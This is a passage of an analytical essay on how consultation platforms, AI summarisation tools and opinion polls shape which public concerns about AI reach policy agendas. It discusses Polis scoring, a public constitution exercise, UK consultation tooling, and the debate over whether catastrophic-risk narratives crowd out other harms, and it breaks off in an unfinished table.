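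The formula gives lower priority to statements that few people support. Other things being equal, a statement that 10% of voters agree with has 1/25 of the priority of one that 50% agree with. Statements that many people pass on also appear less often. *Comment Routing*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, mentions a debate about whether this hurts experts, since people may pass on technical language. A statement about protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained AI) could appear less often for this reason.

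Polis then uses the votes to find groups of people with similar opinions. It counts an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, places the remaining people on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together. A second algorithm then divides them into two to five groups.

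Finally, Polis scores each statement by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

score = P₁ × P₂ × … , where P = (agreements in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

The score is close to 1 only if nearly everyone in every group agrees.

### A mild statement against a strongly held one

Suppose 100 people vote on three statements about AI. Polis sorts them into two groups, one of 70 and one of 30, and everyone in the smaller group is a working artist.

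| Statement | Agree, larger group (70) | Agree, artists (30) | Total | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies should be honest about what their products can't do | 56 | 24 | 80 | 0.62 |
| Schools should teach every pupil to use chatbots | 70 | 6 | 76 | 0.22 |
| AI companies should need an artist's consent to train on their work | 14 | 30 | 44 | 0.20 |

The score keeps the larger group from outvoting the artists. A popularity ranking would put the statement about schools almost level with the one about honesty, but Polis puts it far behind because few artists support it.

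The score doesn't help the artists get their concern onto the agenda. All 30 want a consent rule and may depend on it for their income, but it ranks last. Participants can only vote agree, disagree or pass, so they can't show that one statement matters far more to them than the others. The winning statement is also the least informative, because hardly anyone would disagree that companies should be honest.

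An organizer would miss the artists' concern only by ignoring everything except the statements with the highest scores. Polis also lists the statements that best distinguish each group from everyone else, and the consent rule would be near the top of the artists' list.

Multiplying the rates can also give a statement with uneven support across groups a higher score than one with the same total support spread evenly. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) considers a statement that 60 of 100 people support, again with groups of 70 and 30. The statement scores 0.36 if 60% of each group supports it, but 0.43 if 30 people in each group do, which is 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group, so the evenly supported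 statement would score higher there.

Blair and colleagues mainly criticize both platforms for relying on a single division into groups. A statement about chatbots could unite the two main groups but divide parents from everyone else, and the score would not show it. Their alternative scores a statement by using every other statement in turn to split people into those who approve of that other statement and those who don't. It measures how well the scored statement does on both sides of each split, then averages the results. In tests on data from French presidential elections and from Polis, this method held up significantly better than Polis's when votes were missing, which matters in practice because most participants vote on only a small share of the statements.

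### The public constitution exercise

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into technology, used Polis to ask Americans how a chatbot should behave. They wanted to write a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic could use to train a model.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a consultation with 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because participants in a pilot had struggled with the task. The sample therefore left out people who may be affected by AI without having heard much about it.

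Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each (the paper gives the average as 34). They had to vote on 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. This requirement reduced repeats and nonsense.

Moderation left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total. The researchers had decided in advance to remove duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were hateful, offensive, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand. Where possible, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. But they defined relevance narrowly. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. Participants never got to vote on that idea, although it clearly answered the question of how an AI should behave.

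The researchers then ranked the remaining statements by their Polis score. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Polis had found two groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85% agreement in each. If fewer than about 72% of one group agreed, the statement was excluded even if the other group was unanimous. More than half of the 275 statements fell below the cut-off.

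After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles. Some are mild and give a model very little guidance, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "more convenient". Others are more specific, including one about adapting to people with disabilities, which had no close match in Anthropic's own constitution. Its inclusion shows that a concern that directly affects a minority can succeed if most other people support it.

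The ranking removed statements about values when the groups disagreed on them. One would have put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles up to the model, which is a serious gap in a document meant to guide difficult decisions.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly true, because a simple majority was not enough to add a principle. The paper lists groups of 708 and 386 people (a total of 1,094, although only 1,002 took part), and neither group could add a principle that the other rejected.

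The exercise had a direct effect, which is unusual for a public consultation. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's, keeping everything else the same. The first showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did about as well on language and math. Huang and colleagues also published the anonymized votes and statements, so outsiders can check what the moderators removed and try a different cut-off.

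### The Make.org consultation before the Paris summit

Before France hosted an international summit on AI in February 2025, the civic platform Make.org and four partners, including the university Sciences Po, asked the public how AI could serve the public good. They wanted to involve citizens and civil society in the summit.

The consultation ran from September 18 to November 4, 2024. Make.org's results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, reports 11,661 participants, 649 proposals and 121,325 votes. That is more than eleven times as many people as in the constitution exercise, but they voted only about ten times each. They were volunteers rather than a representative sample. People aged 25 to 44 made up 29% of the population but cast 18% of the votes, while people aged 55 and over made up 42% and cast 53%. This could have affected which concerns did well,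 since people in the middle of their careers may worry more about AI and jobs than retired people do.

Make.org's algorithm used the numbers of people who agreed and disagreed with each proposal, along with labels that voters could add, such as "favourite", "realistic" or "nonsense". It then grouped the best proposals into broad ideas:

| Leading idea | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|
| Monitor the expansion of AI and define its role in society | 86% |
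| Harmonize ethics and global governance | 85% |
| Use AI to safeguard democracies | 84% |
| Strengthen the laws on how people use AI | 81% |

These ideas are so broad that a government could accept all four without changing a policy. The proposals that divided people were more specific. One said that people should stop using AI, and 49% of voters agreed while 39% disagreed. Another called for a ban, with 44% for and 38% against. Voters split evenly, at 43% each, on using AI to simplify all administrative procedures. Make.org published these in a separate list of controversial proposals, so someone who read only the leading ideas would not learn that so many participants wanted to give up AI.

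Any effect on the summit is hard to see. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, promises to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides. The first goal resembles the consultation's subject, but the organizers chose that subject before anyone submitted a proposal. Better evidence of influence would be a specific commitment that matched a popular proposal and that governments had not already planned.

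### Rules that make room for more groups

Researchers have tested ways to choose statements that represent more people than choosing by popularity or cross-group agreement does. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* adds the justified representation (JR) rule to an ordinary ranking. Each step adds the comment that would be approved by the most people who don't yet have a comment they like. At least n/k of these people must approve of it, where n is the total number of people and k is the number of slots. When no comment qualifies, the remaining slots go to the comments with the highest scores.

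The researchers tried this on Remesh data from ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble. For each question, they chose eight comments with three different scoring methods:

| Scoring method | People with no comment they approved of | The same, with the JR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% |
| Lowest approval among left, center and right | 15% | 4% |
| A program that rates the text for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% |

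The rule reduced total scores on the original measures only modestly, by roughly 5% for approvals, 6% for cross-party approval and 15% for the text ratings. Satisfying the rule took at most two comments per question, so at least six of the eight slots remained free.

Scoring by cross-party approval alone satisfied the JR rule on only half of the questions. The comments on a slate can each appeal to some people on the left, in the center and on the right, but all to the same people. The text ratings ignored votes but satisfied the rule on all ten questions. The researchers suggest that respectful, well-reasoned comments may appeal to many kinds of people, or that Remesh's software may overestimate support for longer comments.

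That second possibility affects the whole experiment. Each participant had voted on only a few comments, so the researchers relied on a model to predict the rest. They also reranked old data and did not show the new slates to anyone.

The JR rule is also easy to satisfy when votes are yes or no. In the example with the artists, suppose the slate has ten slots and includes the statements about honesty and schools. At most six people would approve of nothing on the slate. Claiming a slot takes ten people, so the slate would satisfy the rule without the consent statement. The audit of Meta's forums was stricter because it compared how well each question served people, not only whether they approved of it.

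The February 2026 study *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* compared more rules on six questions from the same Remesh data, with 105 to 307 participants each. It called a question controversial if more than 20% of participants approved of none of five randomly chosen opinions. On the two controversial questions, choosing the most popular opinions left at least as many participants without an opinion they approved of as choosing at random did, and sometimes more. Choosing by cross-party agreement did better, but usually not as well as the rules that guarantee representation.

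The researchers' own rule did best with two or three slots. It divides people about equally among the chosen opinions, so a couple of popular opinions can't represent everyone, and it tries to avoid near-duplicates. With more slots, a method that only looked for varied opinions sometimes did better than the JR rule. No method was best on every measure. The results were similar on data from a virtual UK citizens' assembly where the researchers had everyone's actual votes, which gives some reason to trust the predicted votes. Still, two controversial questions about protests are a narrow basis for choosing a rule for AI consultations.

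The August 2026 paper *Rules Before Oracles* presents a selection rule that participants can check for themselves. The rule uses only public information about who endorsed each argument and which arguments people have linked as supporting or rebutting others, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Each voter can adjust how much the links count. The researchers tested the rule in about 17,000 simulations with artificial participants and measured the share of all the reasons raised so far that appeared on each voter's slate.

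On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule came within 0.035 of the highest share any method could have achieved. This suggests that a secret algorithm could do little better. When every submission gave a real reason, the rule covered no more reasons than a random slate. It covered more than a random slate when some submissions contained no reasons, which is more realistic.

When an organized group in the simulations flooded the system with submissions making the same point, the share of reasons covered fell from 0.81 to 0.34. Adjusting the weights for the number of separate authors raised it to only 0.44, so a comment campaign could still crowd out most other reasons. Real people may behave differently from simulated ones, but publishing the rule at least lets them see how a campaign affected the result.

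Few organizers use methods like these. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) surveys text-based platforms for large groups and finds that almost all the work on choosing representative sets of ideas is academic. Stanford's slate tool is an exception, but it serves small video discussions, which the survey does not cover.

### Sorting written responses with Consult

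Most government consultations ask for written answers instead of votes. The UK government runs about 500 a year, and analyzing them takes around 75,000 working days, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). That averages 150 working days per consultation. The government's AI incubator built a tool called Consult to do most of this work, and *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says initial tests suggested it would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods.

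Consult uses a language model to suggest themes for each question. Officials can add, edit or remove themes, and the tool then assigns each response to one or more of them. The list of themes is a filter because the tool can't count a concern that has no theme. This happened with copyright in one analysis of the White House comments.

The first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with six open questions and about 2,000 responses. The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) gives Consult an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1 and says it ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did. F1 combines precision (P), the share of the tool's labels that were correct, with recall (R), the share of the correct labels that it found:

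F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A tool can make many mistakes and still rank the themes correctly. Suppose reviewers find 100 responses about safety, and the tool also finds 100, but only 76 of them are the same. The tool has missed 24 responses and wrongly included 24 others, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.76, but the total is still 100.

The ranking is therefore good evidence that Consult can identify the most common themes, but weak evidence that it can identify rare ones. If reviewers applied 1,000 labels and only five were for a particular concern, missing all five would lower recall by half a percentage point and barely change the ranking.

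The reviewers also seem to have started from Consult's labels and corrected them, so they may have accepted some labels they would not have chosen themselves, which would make the score too high. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds. That may be enough to check the labels on a short answer, but not to think about what a long one adds. But human reviewers disagree with each other, so even a perfect tool would probably not score 1.

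The government has since tested Consult on a call for evidence from the Independent Water Commission and on old consultations. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers a second tool that does similar work under human oversight.

### Do summaries drop minority views?

A count of themes shows how many people raised each one, but a written summary may leave out a small theme entirely. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this by collecting 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions and asking them whether they thought their view was a minority one. Language models then summarized the 1,000 opinions on each question, and the researchers scored how well each summary represented each person.

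On the question about tariffs, the summaries represented people with minority views less well than everyone else. The researchers think a model could overlook these views more easily because relatively few people expressed them. This is a problem for AI consultations, where a rare concern may come from the only people who have seen a particular harm. People don't always know whether their views are unusual, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that differed from the rest.

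Asking a model to pick opinions instead of summarizing them causes other problems. In the February 2026 comparison, the researchers left ChatGPT out of the main results because it sometimes returned fewer opinions than they had asked for.

Models also tend to leave out personal experience when they write comments. *DOCKET* (2026) compared real comments on US regulations with ones that models wrote in the role of different groups. About 60% of the claims in the models' comments were about procedure, compared with 16% in the real ones. Only 0.8% of the models' claims were based on experience. In the real comments, companies wrote mostly about costs, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety, so officials needed all of them to get the full range of concerns.

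This experiment is a good reason not to use simulated comments to fill in for groups that didn't respond. In the Senate, one mother mentioned a contract that capped a chatbot company's liability at $100, which a model playing a worried parent would be unlikely to bring up. The experiment doesn't show that summaries lose the same material, since summarizing comments is a different task from writing them.

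### What a human check can catch

In May 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said officials would always use an interactive dashboard to review Consult's themes and how it sorted responses. Computer Weekly reported that the government planned to use the tool on major consultations without full manual review. Both can be true if officials check the themes and a selection of responses, but this kind of check finds some mistakes much more easily than others.

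Checking a random sample of responses works well for finding common errors. If Consult mislabels a quarter of responses, an official who reads 100 at random will find about 25 mistakes. Someone who knows the subject can also notice when a theme is too vague or combines two opposing views. For example, a theme called "copyright and AI training" could include both artists who want payment and companies that want an exemption.

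Rare omissions are much harder to find. Suppose five of 2,000 responses describe the same unexpected harm and the tool puts them under a general theme. A random sample of 100 responses has only a 23% chance of including even one of the five. To have a 95% chance, officials would need to read about 900 responses, nearly half the total. Even then, they might see only one and not realize it was part of a pattern.

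A summary can leave out a concern even when every sentence in it is accurate, so checking it for mistakes won't reveal the omission. Officials would be more likely to find missing concerns if they read the responses that fit the themes least well. Software that looks for unusual opinions, like the program in the 2025 study, could help find these responses. But it would also turn up jokes and off-topic remarks, so someone would still have to decide which responses were worth passing on.

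## Whether dramatic AI risks crowd out other concerns

A summary can leave out a concern because few people raised it or because a more alarming subject takes up the available attention. Some critics say that talk of AI catastrophes distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Others say that policymakers ignore catastrophic risks because no such catastrophe has happened yet.

### Two opposite complaints

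A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee similarly called fears for human survival exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives researchers' limited resources as a practical reason to deal with more urgent harms first.

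One version of the argument is that talk of extinction increases hype about AI, which attracts investment and gives technology executives a bigger part in the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds that the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and that more investment would not necessarily reduce work on present harms. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and argue for self-regulation could be a distraction.

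*Big bang, low bar* makes the opposite complaint about the *Nature* editorial. It argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A similar dispute followed an earlier survey by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, in which most experts put superintelligent AI more than 25 years away. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that the experts saw no threat. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that a distant catastrophe is still worth preparing for. It also pointed out that the same answers could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

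The two sides disagree partly about what counts as evidence. Researchers can count the people whom a biased program wrongly denied a loan, but they can only estimate the chance of losing control of AI. An organizer who insists on documented cases will always choose biased lending over loss of control. Multiplying probability by damage may favor loss of control, but the result depends on a probability that nobody can check.

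Some writers reject the idea that dramatic AI risks compete with other concerns. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people who worry about one danger from AI generally don't worry less about others. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. For example, AI-generated disinformation could weaken trust in a government just before it has to respond to a pandemic, so questions about disinformation would also bear on catastrophic risk.

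### Why frightening risks might win

Research on other technologies suggests why a dramatic risk might have an advantage over other concerns. Psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports that people judge a danger as greater when it inspires dread, that is, when it seems uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. Unfamiliarity also affects how people see a danger. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings were close to estimates of annual deaths.

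An AI that escapes human control is both dreadful and unfamiliar, which makes it more frightening than a program that unfairly rejects job applicants, even if that program affects millions of people. People also care about things that a death count leaves out, such as whether those at risk chose to take the risk, so Slovic did not conclude that the public was simply wrong.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, explains how a worry can spread. People who know little about a risk take other people's concern as evidence, and some repeat the concern to stay in good standing with their group. Each repetition makes the risk easier to call to mind, so it seems more plausible to the next person. Activists and companies can deliberately start such a cascade by publicizing a striking case. Upvoting works similarly on a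 page that shows the totals, because early votes attract more votes.

Neither theory implies that extinction will get more attention than every other concern. A cascade can start just as easily from a story about one child and a chatbot. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence contain vivid stories that are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

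Dread can also lead people to avoid thinking about a risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, concern rose more in response to nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organizations, so they were looking for messages that mobilize people rather than measuring which risks people think about most.

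### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

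The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, the second read about immediate harms, the third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

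The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Judgment of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12, not significant |
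| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant (second) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline (second) | +0.11, not significant |

The table treats a result as significant only if it stayed significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69 across the three experiments, so without the correction a few would probably have looked significant by chance. The drop of 0.42, the main evidence for distraction, had an adjusted p-value of 0.051, narrowly missing the usual cutoff of 0.05. It did not appear in the larger third experiment. But that experiment had no British participants and asked everyone to rate every statement, while the earlier ones had shown each person one statement per category, so it was not an exact repeat.

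Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. These overall ratings are less certain than the differences between groups. Random assignment made the groups comparable with each other, but the participants were volunteers from the research platform Prolific and may not represent the country.

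The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But the experiments measured opinions only around the time of reading, so they can't show the effect of years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also collected their data before the warnings about rogue AI agents in 2026.

### Ratings can rise while slots stay fixed

People can become more worried about catastrophe without worrying less about anything else, but a panel with time for ten questions can take more about catastrophe only by taking fewer about other concerns. Suppose 100 people each submit one question about their greatest worry. All of them rate their worry about present harms at 7 out of 10. Twenty rate catastrophe at 8, 30 at 6 and 50 at 4, so 20 ask about catastrophe and 80 ask about present harms. If an organizer divides the ten slots in proportion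 to the questions submitted, present harms get eight and catastrophe gets two.

Now suppose the news raises everyone's rating of catastrophe by two points and leaves present harms at 7. Catastrophe becomes the greatest worry of 50 people instead of 20, so the slots split five to five. Present harms lose three slots, although nobody cares about them any less. If the slots went to the most popular questions instead, and each side voted only for its own, one more person switching to catastrophe could give it all ten.

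The headlines in the experiments had a much smaller effect. They shifted ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant after correction. A shift that small would change the top concern only for people who were already nearly undecided.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, also concludes that the experiments count against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

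Studies of public debate offer some support for the view that dramatic AI risks crowd out other concerns. Hoes and Gilardi cite an analysis of UK headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage often matches existential risk themes. *WHO and artificial intelligence* says that academic and public debate mostly repeats "strong" narratives about AI. But "strong" narratives include any account of AI as a powerful force whose harms need urgent action, so a report about mass unemployment could count as one. Neither finding shows that dramatic risks displace other concerns, since a newspaper that runs more stories about extinction may also run more about bias.

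Researchers would have to follow the same institution over time to measure crowding out. They could count a legislature's AI hearings, and the questions on each subject at those hearings, before and after a surge in coverage of catastrophic risks. If questions about discrimination fell while the number of hearings stayed the same, that would suggest crowding out. If the legislature added hearings, questions on both subjects could increase. Fear of catastrophe may create new opportunities to raise questions about AI, and the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit is arguably an example.

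During the drafting of the EU code, large-scale discrimination became an optional risk while loss of human oversight stayed mandatory. This may not be a case of displacement, because the mandatory list had no fixed length and could have included both. Lobbying could explain the change without any competition for attention.

### What people worry about when pollsters ask

Unlike an open consultation, a good poll also reaches people who would never write to a government. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random and left out polls that anyone could join. As an example of how those polls can go wrong, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel.

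All five surveys found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, the ratio of the first group to the second was about two to one.

People in these polls don't seem to choose between dramatic and familiar risks when they can rate both. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing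 with China, which had been a major theme of the Senate hearings and forums.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52% may not have had everyday harms in mind, since a person could use AI to make a biological weapon. Still, someone who saw only the first result might put more questions about runaway AI on a slate than the public would.

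YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Both groups lived through the same events, so vivid news alone doesn't explain the difference. Kuran and Sunstein's theory could explain it if people mainly pick up worries from their own political side.

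### How a poll filters concerns

A poll with a perfect sample can still miss a concern because of how its questions are designed. The simplest example is whether they include a middle option. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good, almost four times the share who were more excited than concerned in Pew's survey. The questions differ in other ways too, but many people without a strong view probably pick a side only when there is no middle option.

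A fixed list matters more for agendas, since people can choose only from what is on it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. The two electricity options together drew 53%. If the list had instead combined them and split jobs into layoffs and lower wages, electricity might have looked even more dominant. Neither list would show how many people would have picked a danger that was not listed.

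Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). It asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. According to Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 27% wrote about the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% about misinformation, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other misuse. New Space Economy reports that 9% wrote about job losses.

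That 9% amounts to only about 5% of all adults. Yet when pollsters ask directly about jobs, most people expect losses. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that seven in ten thought AI would cut jobs. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey covered by Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in ten expected fewer US jobs over the next decade.

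The results are consistent. A person can expect job losses and still think misinformation is the main danger, and an open question that asks for one reason records only the misinformation. The direct question measures how widespread a belief is but can make it seem more pressing than people feel it to be. An organizer who wants both kinds of information should ask the open question first, so that a list doesn't influence the answers.

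Open questions have their own wording effects. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, studied the question pollsters had used since the 1930s, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In September 2009 they randomly assigned 906 adults to one of four versions:

| What the question asked for | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
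|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% |

In the last version, more people named the environment than any other problem. The phrase "if nothing is done" lets people name a problem they expect someone to solve. A telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November gave similar results, with the environment rising from 2% to 21%. Neither version measures the public's true priorities, since one covers present national problems and the other covers future global ones. But a legislature that relied on the traditional question would have concluded that hardly anyone cared about the environment.

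For the same reason, a poll that asks about the biggest AI problem today would probably find more concern about chatbots and scams than about slower or later dangers. Nobody has tested this by asking Yeager and colleagues' four versions of the question about AI.

### The dispute over AI Impacts' extinction questions

The same problem affects surveys of experts. AI Impacts, a research organization, asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or more, and news outlets around the world reported the figure. AI Impacts had received money from funders in effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction risk as a priority.

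Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. He thought the survey focused on how much to worry instead of carefully analyzing each risk. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main conferences on AI ethics.

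Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered many of the criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six major venues, and 2,778 replied, or 15%. Grace makes several points about bias:

- The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.
- Half the respondents got a question about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction.
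- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest partway through.
- Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%.

The last point is the most convincing. If people worried about extinction had been especially keen to respond, removing everyone with a strong interest should have lowered the median. People like Dietterich, who read the questions and left, could still have lower estimates. But Grace says only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction first came up on the third page.

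Another objection is that the number itself depends on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than other respondents'. Grace replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who meant a tiny number would have entered 0% or 1% instead of 5%. But Grace accepts that experts' predictions vary with the wording and that the figures are rough estimates.

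Grace's defense mostly addresses who answered and whether they meant what they wrote, so it is less effective against Dietterich's complaint about the choice of questions. A survey can measure opinions about extinction accurately and still help set the agenda, because journalists get a memorable percentage for extinction and perhaps none for discrimination. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask about extinction, without excluding other subjects. That is reasonable, but the complaint will remain until a survey of similar size produces equally prominent numbers for other risks.

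### Concerns with no event and no organized group

Bereaved parents gave senators a specific event to respond to, and artists who commented on the AI Action Plan had a shared interest and a letter they could copy. Some concerns have no such event or organized group behind them. For example, a government might let AI systems decide more and more benefit claims, tax disputes and budget requests because each step saves money. After 20 years, its officials might no longer understand the decisions well enough to overrule them. People would have lost much of their influence, but not on any single day, and there would be no obvious victim to call as a witness.

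Hoes and Gilardi cite work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh that distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, caused by a sudden event, from "accumulative" ones that build up through many smaller harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments compared existential risks with immediate ones, so they provide little evidence about a danger that starts with ordinary present harms and slowly becomes catastrophic.

Pew's open answers suggest that many people have a related worry. The erosion of human abilities and connections was the most common reason for seeing high risks, ahead of misinformation, loss of control and crime. One teacher wrote about children losing curiosity and the ability to solve problems. This erosion differs from a society losing power over its institutions, but both are gradual and lack an obvious culprit. None of the concerns reported from the Politico list resembles the worry about lost abilities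 and connections, and none of the six Oversight of AI hearings was about it.

AI Impacts' survey asked about loss of influence and extinction in the same question, which Grace says makes it unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other terrible outcomes in mind, and Grace warns that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "disempowerment". Headlines that reported only extinction therefore left out a concern that respondents may have shared, and separate questions would show how many did.

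Technical language is another obstacle. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that surveys of the public ask about general attitudes and avoid terms such as "algorithmic bias". On some AI questions, around a fifth of people still say they are not sure. Avoiding jargon is good practice, but pollsters are less likely to ask about a concern that takes a paragraph to explain. They could describe a concrete case instead, such as a benefits office that can no longer explain its decisions.

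People far from Washington and Brussels may have concerns that fit neither side of the dispute. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of catastrophe nor a focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do in the global South. It mentions the damage that disinformation had already done in Kenya before large language models existed. Even a carefully worded poll of Americans can't show how many people elsewhere share such a concern.

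## A procedure for choosing the questions at an AI hearing

Polls can show what people worry about, but a committee still has to turn hundreds of answers into a few questions. Suppose a legislative committee in a country with 50 million adults will question AI companies and researchers in two months, and has time for ten questions. Legislatures, cities and researchers have used most of the steps below separately, but the whole procedure is untested. The figures for this committee are made up.

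| Week | What the committee does |
|---|---|
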